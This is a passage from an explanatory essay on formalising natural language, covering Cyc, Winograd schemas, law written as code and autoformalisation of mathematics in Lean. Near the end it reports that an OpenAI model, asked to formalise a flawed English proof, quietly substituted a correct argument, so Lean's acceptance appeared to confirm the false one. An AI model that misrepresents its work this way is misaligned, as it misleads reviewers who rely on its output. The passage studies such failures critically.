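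Former employees have written online that many of Cyc's results for clients came from algorithms programmers built for the job, and that they could not tell how much the common-sense knowledge contributed. These comments are unverified, but the published record does not contradict them.

### Failure, or half of a solution

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because all this work produced no evidence of general intelligence. This standard is fair, since general intelligence was Lenat's own aim, but it is very high. Giving machines enough background knowledge to interpret ordinary requests would have been a smaller achievement. The evidence about translation suggests that Cyc did not manage that either, at least not without a person to confirm its interpretation.

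Others have been kinder about Cyc. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls the system "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation", and considers its secrecy the biggest problem for academics. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, but thinks capturing the world takes more than logic.

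In a 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc and language models could make up for each other's weaknesses. Language models can produce text on almost any subject, but some of it is made up, and they cannot reliably show how they reached an answer. Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact, but it contains too little knowledge and handles English poorly. Lenat and Marcus propose having a language model translate text into CycL. Cyc would then repair the translation, check it against its existing knowledge and work out the consequences.

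Lenat and Marcus tested the first step by asking GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question about whether the person addressed had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The output looked nearly right at first, but in the formula the date touched the object, several predicates were wrong, and the word "you" was missing. They thought this might still be easier for Cyc to work from than English alone. Current models are far more capable, so the example doesn't show much about them.

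Cyc could reject this formula because dates do not touch things. It would have no such reason to reject a formula with the wrong day, or one about a green object, since both describe something that could easily have happened. Common-sense knowledge can therefore be used to rule out nonsensical translations, but not plausible ones that differ from what the speaker said.

Cyc did better in a project where it had to check guesses that came from data. Researchers had databases that linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, but many of the correlations were accidental. To give the researchers a reason to believe or doubt each one, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could lead from the mutation to a disease such as early osteoporosis. A chain might imply something else they could look up, such as slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D in the patient. Lenat and Marcus say starting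 from correlations was much faster than having Cyc search for causes without them.

Liu finds a tension in the plan for translation. Lenat had always said that translating English into CycL requires common sense, and that a network trained from scratch on text could not acquire it. If language models can do the translation, one of these claims must be wrong. A defender could reply that the model only has to produce a rough draft, and that Cyc contributes the common sense when it corrects it, but this reply becomes weaker as the drafts improve.

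### Winograd schemas and language models

In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday knowledge. He answered, "Nobody knows", and expected experience to settle the question. Winograd's sentence about the councillors eventually became a way to settle it.

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). People find these easy. Grammar alone can't resolve the pronoun, and Levesque tried to choose sentences where simple word statistics couldn't either. At a 2016 contest, the best program solved 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems.

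In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le tried the challenge with a language model. They replaced the pronoun with each possible answer and had the model estimate which of the two complete sentences was more probable. If the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, "the trophy is too big" should be more probable than "the suitcase is too big". This method got 64% of Levesque's problems right without any hand-written knowledge. By 2019 newer models with extra training on similar sentences scored above 90%. Vid Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and two colleagues later reviewed this history and declared the challenge defeated. In the same year, Lenat was still suggesting to Stephen Wolfram that Cyc could solve it in combination with Wolfram's system, but Cycorp never published a score.

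The result counts against Lenat's belief that statistics could not resolve such questions. In one of his examples, a boy rests his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". Lenat argued that because "toes" and "sock" often occur together, word statistics would not reveal that "sock" was a typing error for "dock". That is true of a program that counts pairs of words, but a language model uses the whole sentence, including "wooden".

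High scores do not prove that a model has the knowledge people use. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in Levesque's sentences. In 2019 they collected about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those with obvious patterns. The best models of the time scored between 59 and 79%, depending on how much training they received, compared with 94% for people. The gap has since narrowed, with OpenAI reporting 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. The filtering therefore held scores down for a few years, and we can infer little from the 2019 results about the systems people use now.

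So nobody had to write down the background knowledge before machines could interpret everyday language. But language models do not provide a list of steps as Cyc does. A person can inspect Cyc's six rules about the smiling parent and correct a wrong one, whereas a language model's choice of "trophy" comes from billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote.

Both approaches work best where almost everyone would give the same answer. Lenat gives a different kind of example, in which a user of a simulator for training air traffic controllers asks for the destination of Flight 803, which has just been diverted to O'Hare airport in Chicago. Common sense may show whether the user wants the name of a city or of a runway. But the user might mean either today's airplane or the scheduled route, and choosing between those requires information about why this user is asking.

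## Law and rules for AI written as program code

Laws and contracts might seem easier to formalise than common sense, because lawyers already write them down and try to make them exact. Wolfram's *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016) proposed expressing them in a "symbolic discourse language", a computer language that could describe human affairs in general. He presented the plan as a new attempt at Leibniz's dream. He also wanted to use the language to write a constitution for how AI systems should behave.

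### One standard meaning for each word

Wolfram planned to extend the Wolfram Language, his company's programming language, which includes many facts about the world. In English "plus" can refer to an advantage or a wire, but in the Wolfram Language it only adds things such as numbers, and "New York City" refers only to the legal entity with its legal borders. By 2016 the language had a detailed definition of a banana but could not express the rest of "you should eat a banana". To add "eat", its designers would pick a standard meaning, perhaps "ingestion of food by a person (or animal)", and ignore uses like "this function eats its arguments". "You" would become a variable that someone would set to a particular person.

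Wolfram wrote that he wanted "just to capture some meaning that one can then compute with", and did not claim that this would preserve everything English speakers mean. A program could translate existing contracts and let a person choose between possible readings, but he expected lawyers to start writing directly in the new language before long. They would then have to check that its standard meanings suited their purpose. For example, a library rule against eating that used the standard "eat" would ban chewing gum only if the language's designers had counted gum as food.

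Wolfram gave the example of telling an AI to "go get some cookies from the store". The speaker assumes that the AI will pay, but it might work out how to steal the cookies. He proposed giving the AI a code of conduct in the form of computable laws, so that people do not have to rule out theft every time they want something. This would supply the background knowledge that all requests share, but not this speaker's own preferences, such as cookies without nuts or spending no more than a few dollars on delivery. Wolfram also wanted the code to cover ethics, since an AI can lie and cheat without breaking the law, though he admitted that people have written down their ethics much less fully than their laws.

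### Why Wolfram expects surprises

Wolfram did not think such a code would make AI systems predictable. Some programs are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by running them. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, from the same month, he illustrated this with rule 30, a very simple program that fills in a grid row by row and produces a pattern that seems to stay complicated forever. He argued that much of the world works like this, so any set of laws for AIs will have unintended consequences that no finite check could rule out.

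This argument shows that no general method can foresee everything that every set of rules will lead to, but some guarantees can still hold. If a program has no command for deleting files and no way to acquire one, it will not delete files, even if the rest of its behaviour is hard to predict. Wolfram himself expected that modest amounts of computation would answer many of the questions people ask about contracts. The argument also does not establish how serious the surprises would be.

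Wolfram's other difficulty is deciding what the constitution should contain. Suppose an AI is meant to make people happy, and it can give three people happiness scores of either 4, 4 and 10 or 5, 5 and 5. The first option has the higher average (6 against 5), and the second has the higher median (5 against 4). A precise language can express either goal, but Wolfram saw no mathematical way to choose between them.

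In a later interview, quoted in the forum post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he said that there is no mathematical definition of what people want AIs to be like, and that no fixed collection of principles would be enough to constrain them. He had been thinking about letting ChatGPT run code on his computer. Without restrictions, it might log into his accounts and send emails, but if he stopped it from changing any file, it could not do much of the work he wanted. His best idea was a list of perhaps two hundred principles from which people could choose which to adopt.

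One reader replied that Wolfram had just condemned this kind of framework. This reply is a little unfair, because a list can help people state their choices even if it doesn't cover every situation. Another reader argued that recognising the right action, like recognising a cat in a picture, requires learning from millions of examples instead of following a list of features. AI companies have since written constitutions for their language models, but in ordinary prose rather than code.

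### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

Programmers were writing real laws as code long before Wolfram's essay. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of a 1981 British law that introduced several new classes of citizenship. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the law's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help.

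The team used the logic behind the programming language Prolog, whose rules have the form "A if B and C". To show A, the computer tries to show B and then C. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the person's father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In shorter notation, with x for a person and y for a date, the program's rule is:

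```
British_citizen(x, from: y, under: 1.1)
  if birthplace(x) = UK
  and birthdate(x) = y
  and y ≥ commencement
  and qualifying_parent(x, y)
```

Commencement is the date the Act took effect. The last line means that x had a qualifying parent on date y, and further rules define who qualifies. When a user asks whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards through the conditions. It prompts the user for when and where Peter was born and who his father is, then for similar facts about the father. The user can also ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached its answer.

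Section 1(2) caused more trouble. It treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the country as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This works for a complete railway timetable, where we can assume that no train leaves at noon if none is listed. But if nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, although the Act is meant to grant it.

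A general solution would have required a more powerful and much slower form of logic, so Sergot and his colleagues had the program treat the contrary as shown only after someone had identified both parents and the user had confirmed that neither qualified. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for cases where someone identifies the parents later and neither qualifies, which removes the reason for the child's citizenship. The program can reveal this gap, but only lawmakers or courts can decide what should happen to the child.

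The team had to revise its rules repeatedly as it worked through the Act. For example, under Section 47 a child can become legitimate when its parents marry, which affects who counts as its father, so the team had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" throughout the program. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A computer can check what follows from them, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Mensfelt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about faithfulness forty years later.

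The Act also uses vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program can assume that they apply and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", or it can let the user decide whether they apply. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that this avoids representing the vague concepts in the program. This is appropriate when a person can judge Peter's character, but an AI that acted on the law without supervision would have nobody to ask.

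In other respects the Act was a good choice. Citizenship depends mainly on dates, places and family relationships, and no court had yet interpreted the Act when the project began. The team found less ambiguity and imprecision than it expected, and could usually identify the intended reading without much difficulty.

### Defaults and exceptions in Catala

Tax and benefit laws usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. Ordinary programming languages handle this badly, because programmers have to gather all the exceptions in one place and put the most specific cases first. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows the structure of the law. The language uses a version of the default reasoning that Cyc's builders also adopted. Programmers paste each paragraph of the law into the file and write the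 code for it directly below, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home keep some of the profit tax-free. The limit is generally $250,000, but $500,000 for married couples who meet the conditions in paragraph A. In simplified form, the program has:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
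  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A single seller with a profit of $400,000 has to count $150,000 of it as income, while a couple who meet the conditions count none. The word "exception" makes the computer use the second definition when both apply. If two definitions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. Cyc would have compared the arguments for each answer, but stopping is safer for a tax bill because the conflict may come from a programmer's mistake or a flaw in the law.

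Writing the program meant settling questions that the text of Section 121 leaves open. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. Catala has no built-in idea of a year, so the programmers had to look up how many days make two years. A separate regulation sets a year at 365 days, so the answer is 730. They also had to determine whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not). Lawyers working with the programmers supplied this kind of knowledge. Together they covered about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions.

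Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and from government orders. Their results matched the official online calculator's in the cases they tried. They then read the calculator's source code, part of a public project called OpenFisca, and found an error. High earners receive less in family benefits, but under one article the income limit does not apply to families with a single child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's programmers had missed this exception and corrected the code after Merigoux and colleagues reported it.

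This is good evidence that careful formalisation can help official software follow the law more accurately. But the researchers, not the computer, found the error, by comparing two programs and then checking the article to see which was right. If both teams had overlooked the exception, comparing the programs would not have revealed the error.

It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code. In an informal test, Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students who had never programmed part of the Section 121 program, in which a "less than or equal" sign had been changed to the opposite. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of them had noticed the error, so five were ready to certify a program that was wrong. The researchers still found the result encouraging after such a short introduction.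 The students did not know American tax law, and lawyers with more training in both the law and Catala would probably do better.

Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that a central step in translating Catala into ordinary program code preserves a program's meaning. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool for testing Catala programs automatically. Neither the proof nor the tool can establish that a Catala rule matches the paragraph of law printed above it, so Catala's designers want lawyers and programmers to write the rules together.

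### Three versions of one statute

If a law had one obvious formal version, people encoding it separately should produce much the same rules. Researchers in Australia tested this in late 2020 with three research assistants who had legal training. In the first week, each assistant worked alone for up to seven and a half hours to encode four sections of the country's Copyright Act, which allow people to use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism or parody. In the second week, the assistants met for two hours to agree on the key terms in three other sections, then encoded those sections separately.

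The researchers compared the coders in pairs, dividing the number of terms or rules the two had in common by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 40 terms and another wrote 60, and they had 25 in common, the similarity would be 50%. The researchers then repeated the comparison after removing superficial differences, such as those in verb tense and name format.

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
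|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, as written | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because people can write the same rule in different ways. One coder might write "if A or B, then C", while another might write two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The figures do not measure how often the three programs would have decided a case differently. They also do not show exactly how much the meeting helped, because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week.

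But some of the differences affected the meaning. The Act lists matters to which people "shall" have regard when they decide whether a use for research or study is fair. One of the three coders did not mark these as obligations. One coder also treated "research or study" as a single condition, so the program could not record that a use was one but not the other. Another coder separated the two. An Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, which favours separating them. The coders had not encoded any court decisions, so they could not have learned this from the text they were given. In Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means, so an encoded version is always one interpretation, however carefully it is checked.

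Encoding is also slow. By one anecdotal estimate, a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of legal text a day. Language models could make this much faster. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University tested several on American rules for food and health benefits, and found that the models could help produce code but people still had to check the results. More recent models would probably make fewer mistakes. A model would still have to choose whether to encode "research or study" as one condition or two, and its choice would have no more authority than a research assistant's. Three identical versions from one model would be weaker evidence than agreement between three lawyers, because the model might repeat the same mistake.

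### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Rules work smoothly in ordinary cases, but at some point it becomes uncertain whether they apply. Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture".

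Hart argued that even careful drafting cannot prevent this problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation and have not decided what they want in situations they have never considered. Suppose the people who wrote the rule wanted to keep the park quiet and safe, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. They may never have considered whether to give up a little quiet so that children could play. In that case, a programmer has no earlier decision to encode, and somebody has to make one now.

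A programmer could define a vehicle as anything with a motor that carries a person. This would settle the case of the toy car, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs and ambulances while allowing a horse and cart. In Catala, the programmer could add exceptions for wheelchairs and ambulances, but only after someone had thought of them.

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied to Hart that even the clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. He imagined patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule should keep it out. A more exact definition of "vehicle" would not help, because the doubt is about why the rule exists.

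Wolfram suggested using neural networks to address some of these problems. For example, a contract might depend on whether fruit is good enough to count as "Fancy Grade", which experts can judge from photographs but cannot easily define. A network would be trained on pictures of fruit that experts had already graded, and both sides would agree in the contract to accept its grades. This should work well for fruit, because the experts mostly agree and new fruit looks much like old fruit. For the park, someone would first have to decide which of the training examples count as vehicles. The network would then classify the war memorial even if no one had considered a case like it. Another drawback, which Wolfram acknowledged, is that people could not read how the network reaches its answers the way they can read a contract.

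Lawmakers can have good reason to accept an exact rule that fits its purpose imperfectly. A minimum voting age of 18 excludes some mature 17-year-olds and includes some immature adults, but everyone can tell who may vote, and no official has to judge anyone's maturity. If lawmakers knowingly choose such a rule, a program that applies it strictly does what they intended. Lawmakers can also choose vague words deliberately. A law that requires "reasonable" steps leaves courts to decide what is reasonable, given the facts of each case. A programmer who replaces "reasonable" with a number takes that decision away from them.

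### Rules for applying rules

If the park's managers add a second rule to explain how to apply the first, people can be unsure how to apply that one too. A third rule would have the same problem.

Ludwig Wittgenstein explored this regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher could explain that "add 2" means the same after 1000 as before, but the pupil may think he has kept to that meaning. Any explanation the teacher gives is another instruction that the pupil can interpret differently. Recanati's argument about background assumptions is similar, since the words that spell out one assumption depend on other assumptions.

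A computer seems to end the regress, because its circuits can follow a rule without another rule to interpret it. When a program adds 2 to 1000, the processor produces 1002 every time, with no further rule for what "add" means. Anyone can run the program to find out how it treats a case. This is an advantage over a written law, which two officials can apply differently.

A computer's circuits determine what it does, but not what it is supposed to do. Suppose a processor stores whole numbers in 16 bits, so that it can represent values from −32,768 to 32,767. If a program adds 2 to 32,766, the result may be −32,768, even though nothing has broken. We call this an error because we wanted the computer to add, and we know what the sum should be. Saul Kripke argued more generally in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that we cannot tell from a machine's behaviour which rule it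 was supposed to follow, because every machine is finite and can break down. We have to consider what its designer intended.

A defender of formalisation can reply that this rarely matters in practice. Wittgenstein himself thought there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that we show this grasp in what we ordinarily do. Nearly everyone who has learned to add continues the series with 1002. Nearly everyone also agrees on whether a person was born in the United Kingdom, and a program can rely on that agreement. This explains why the nationality program worked as well as it did. Where people's judgements differ, as they may about good character, a program can apply one person's answer consistently, but that doesn't make the answer right.

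An error can do much more harm when software repeats it consistently. Australia's "robodebt" system looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on income in each two-week period, but the system often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no income. The software worked as its programmers had written it, but the law did not allow the government to establish debts this way. The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a legal settlement with the people affected was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

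The people subject to a program could agree in advance that the code is the rule, so that there is nothing else it could fail to match. The founders of an investment fund called The DAO tried this in 2016. The fund ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments, and under its terms the code took priority over any English description of it. In June someone noticed that the program paid out money before it updated the investor's balance, so the same money could be withdrawn repeatedly. That person took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about 50 million dollars.

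The withdrawals were arguably legitimate under the fund's own terms, because the code had allowed them. Most of Ethereum's users still regarded them as theft, and in July they changed the shared record so that investors could get their money back. A minority argued that the code was supposed to be final and kept the original record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

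## Translating mathematics into a proof checker's language

Mathematicians agree on what their terms mean far more than lawyers do. The definition of a prime number settles whether any whole number is prime, so there are no borderline cases like Hart's toy car. If people can translate ordinary prose faithfully into a formal language anywhere, they should be able to do it in mathematics.

### What Lean checks

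Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with definitions and theorems from many branches of mathematics. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step of a proof follows logically from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Authors can write "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof, or add their own axioms, but Lean can list both.

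If Lean accepts a proof without gaps or extra axioms, the theorem is almost certainly true as written in Lean. A human referee can rarely offer that much confidence about a long paper. But Lean can't check whether the theorem as written is the one the author meant.

### A maximum that need not be a maximum

A problem from an American school contest in 2000 takes three nonnegative integers A, M and C that add up to 12. It asks for the maximum value of AMC + AM + MC + AC, which is 112. The problem is one of 488 in miniF2F, a collection of contest and textbook problems, each in English and in Lean, that researchers use to test AI systems. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, reproduce the collection's Lean version:

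```
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ)
  (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
  a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second gives the condition, and the third is the claim to prove. Lean accepts a proof of it, but the claim is only that the expression never exceeds 112. The theorem would still be true with 200 in place of 112, although the maximum is not 200. A faithful version also has to state that some choice of numbers reaches 112:

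```
theorem maximum_is_112 :
  IsGreatest {x : ℕ | ∃ a m c : ℕ, a + m + c = 12 ∧
    x = a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c} 112
```

The curly brackets denote the set of all values the expression can take. `IsGreatest` means that 112 is in that set and that no value in the set is larger. 112 is in the set because 4, 4 and 4 give 64 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 112.

Other mistakes come from the way Lean handles operations that sometimes have no answer. Its functions return a value for every input of the right type, so subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, as in 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will accept that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Contradictory conditions also cause mistakes. If a translator added "a > 12" to the contest problem, no numbers would meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a proof that the expression is at most 5,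 or of any other claim.

Even a standard term can have more than one accepted definition. At school, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib's general power function, designed to fit with complex numbers, gives 1 for −8 to the power 1/3. One miniF2F problem about cube roots used this function, which made the Lean statement false for some negative numbers. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement had a counterexample.

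### Errors in the benchmark

People wrote miniF2F's Lean statements, and researchers relied on them for years. Ospanov and colleagues compared these statements with the English versions and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error, and 16 problems were impossible to prove as written, one because of a missing pair of brackets.

Many of the others were easier than the originals. In a 1983 Olympiad problem, students must prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part. Another problem is to find x, given that √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9. The answer is 72, but the Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9).

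A statement that nobody can prove may eventually attract attention, but an oversimplified one only raises the scores of the systems that prove it. To measure this effect, Ospanov and colleagues paired programs that translate problems into Lean with programs that prove them. The best pair solved 77.5% of the test problems when every proof Lean accepted counted, but 49.2% when proofs of oversimplified versions were excluded. After the researchers corrected the English and Lean statements and made them match, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

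Some of the trouble came from the English wording of the problems. A translation program called Kimina failed on the nested square root when the problem used three dots, but succeeded once the researchers spelled out the sequence and its limit. This supports Carr's view that more precise wording helps a machine, although the researchers had to know what the dots meant before they could replace them.

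The corrections can also leave gaps. A 1997 Olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y with x^(y²) = y^x. The expected answer is the list (1, 1), (16, 2) and (27, 3). In one of the corrected Lean versions, the solver has to supply a set and prove that it contains exactly the right pairs. A solver could define the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", and the proof would be trivial. This answer meets the formal requirement, but an examiner would reject it because "find all pairs" implies that the answer should be more explicit than the question.

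### How accurate translation has become

Before language models, most programs that turned mathematical English into formal language accepted only a controlled form of that English. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* notes that such systems may not count as autoformalisation, because they do not handle all of ordinary language.

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that a language model translated 25.3% of a sample of contest problems perfectly into Isabelle, another proof checker's language, as judged by hand. A year later, *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) reported that 16% of one model's Isabelle translations and 18% of its Lean translations were acceptable with minor corrections. The two studies used different models and standards, so their figures are not directly comparable. In one example from the later study, the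 model translated the conclusion correctly but got the assumptions wrong.

By 2025 the developers of Herald, a program that translates into Lean, were reporting about 97% on miniF2F. An automated judge had produced that figure. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check translations by Herald and by Kimina, with these results on the test half of the original collection:

| Program and number of attempts | Automated judge | Lean experts |
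|---|---|---|
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald, 1 attempt | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The judge overestimated the programs' success when they had many attempts and underestimated it when they had one. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 5% of bad translations, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 128 bad translations more than 99% of the time. The gap in the table probably exaggerates the problem, though, because with 128 attempts the experts read only the first translation that Lean could process, so a faithful later attempt would not have counted.

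Kimina's 90.6% is a large improvement on 2022, but Kimina may do less well on unfamiliar problems. The experts' figure fell to 75.4% on versions that restored the original contest wording. Those versions were harder to translate, and Ospanov and colleagues also suspect that the programs had seen some of the old statements in training.

Since then, developers have moved from single problems to whole books and very long proofs. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 Lean declarations that passed the checker. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who disputed the result. One could not find any statement without a fatal error in a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. Another found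 that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit, but the statements they concern had all passed Lean's check.

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from 2026, is much longer, at 13 million lines. Its main statement is still easier to check than a translated textbook, in which the translator could misstate any definition or theorem. The theorem fits on one line: for whole numbers greater than zero, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is greater than 2. A reader who confirms that line and the definitions it uses can rely on Lean to check the proof.

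### Automatic checks of meaning

Herald's automated judge uses back-translation. One language model translates the Lean statement back into English, and another compares the result with the original. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the judge often dismissed small differences that changed the meaning. The first model can also hide a mistake in the Lean. It might translate "≤ 112" as "the maximum is 112", because that is how such problems usually end. The two English texts would then match even though the Lean was wrong. Bastounis and colleagues point out that back-translation is itself a translation, so somebody still has to establish that it is faithful.

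Another check uses a program to prove that two formal versions of a statement are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. If experts trust one version, this seems to avoid English altogether, but it can accept a wrong translation because any two true theorems are equivalent in this sense. For example, a prover can show separately that there are infinitely many odd numbers and infinitely many primes, then conclude that each statement implies the other, even though a translator who wrote "prime" for "odd" made a mistake. Researchers can limit the prover to simple steps, but it will then fail to prove the equivalence of some faithful versions that differ a lot in form.

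New problems usually have no trusted formal version to compare a translation with. The method in *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) produces several translations, looks for ones that are provably equivalent to one another, and compares their back-translations with the original. As with encoded statutes, agreement is weaker evidence when every version comes from the same model.

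A stricter audit can catch more errors. *Fyan* (2026) describes a system that grades how closely a Lean statement follows the text and allows only a fixed list of harmless conversions. Its developers rechecked 300 translations from an existing test of such systems. Of the 150 that the test counted as consistent, they relabelled 56 as inconsistent because these differed from the text by more than a reader could see at a glance. A system that assessed each statement as a whole still accepted 48 of the 56. The new audit rejected 29, so it missed nearly half. The comparison favours the audit because its developers relabelled the translations using the same strict criterion they had built into it.

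Bastounis and colleagues argue that no automatic translator can be faithful in every case. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the equation.

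Here the missing number is easy to spot. For more complicated equations, Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can always tell whether a number defined in this way exists. This would be impossible even with a solution to the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. They call the difficulty ambiguity, but the textbook's sentence has only one reading, which wrongly assumes that a number exists. Their result covers all possible definitions, so it does not show that ordinary textbooks are this hard. A translator could also leave the passage untranslated until someone proved that the number exists.

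### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean versions. They were mostly the work of an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

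Lean is very good at catching sign errors, but only in proofs that someone has formalised. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he was worried about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

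Even when a Lean proof exists, it may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect English proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took this result as confirmation of the English proof would have accepted a false factorisation.

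The researchers found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI had published in September, about whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. One bound claimed in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and mathematicians have to check the other themselves.

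Formal proofs can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. With an earlier release of ten results, in August, OpenAI included a file listing the main theorems and their locations in the Lean code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, points out that anyone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. They would also have to check the definitions behind those statements. OpenAI's file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

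## Turning requests for software into checkable specifications

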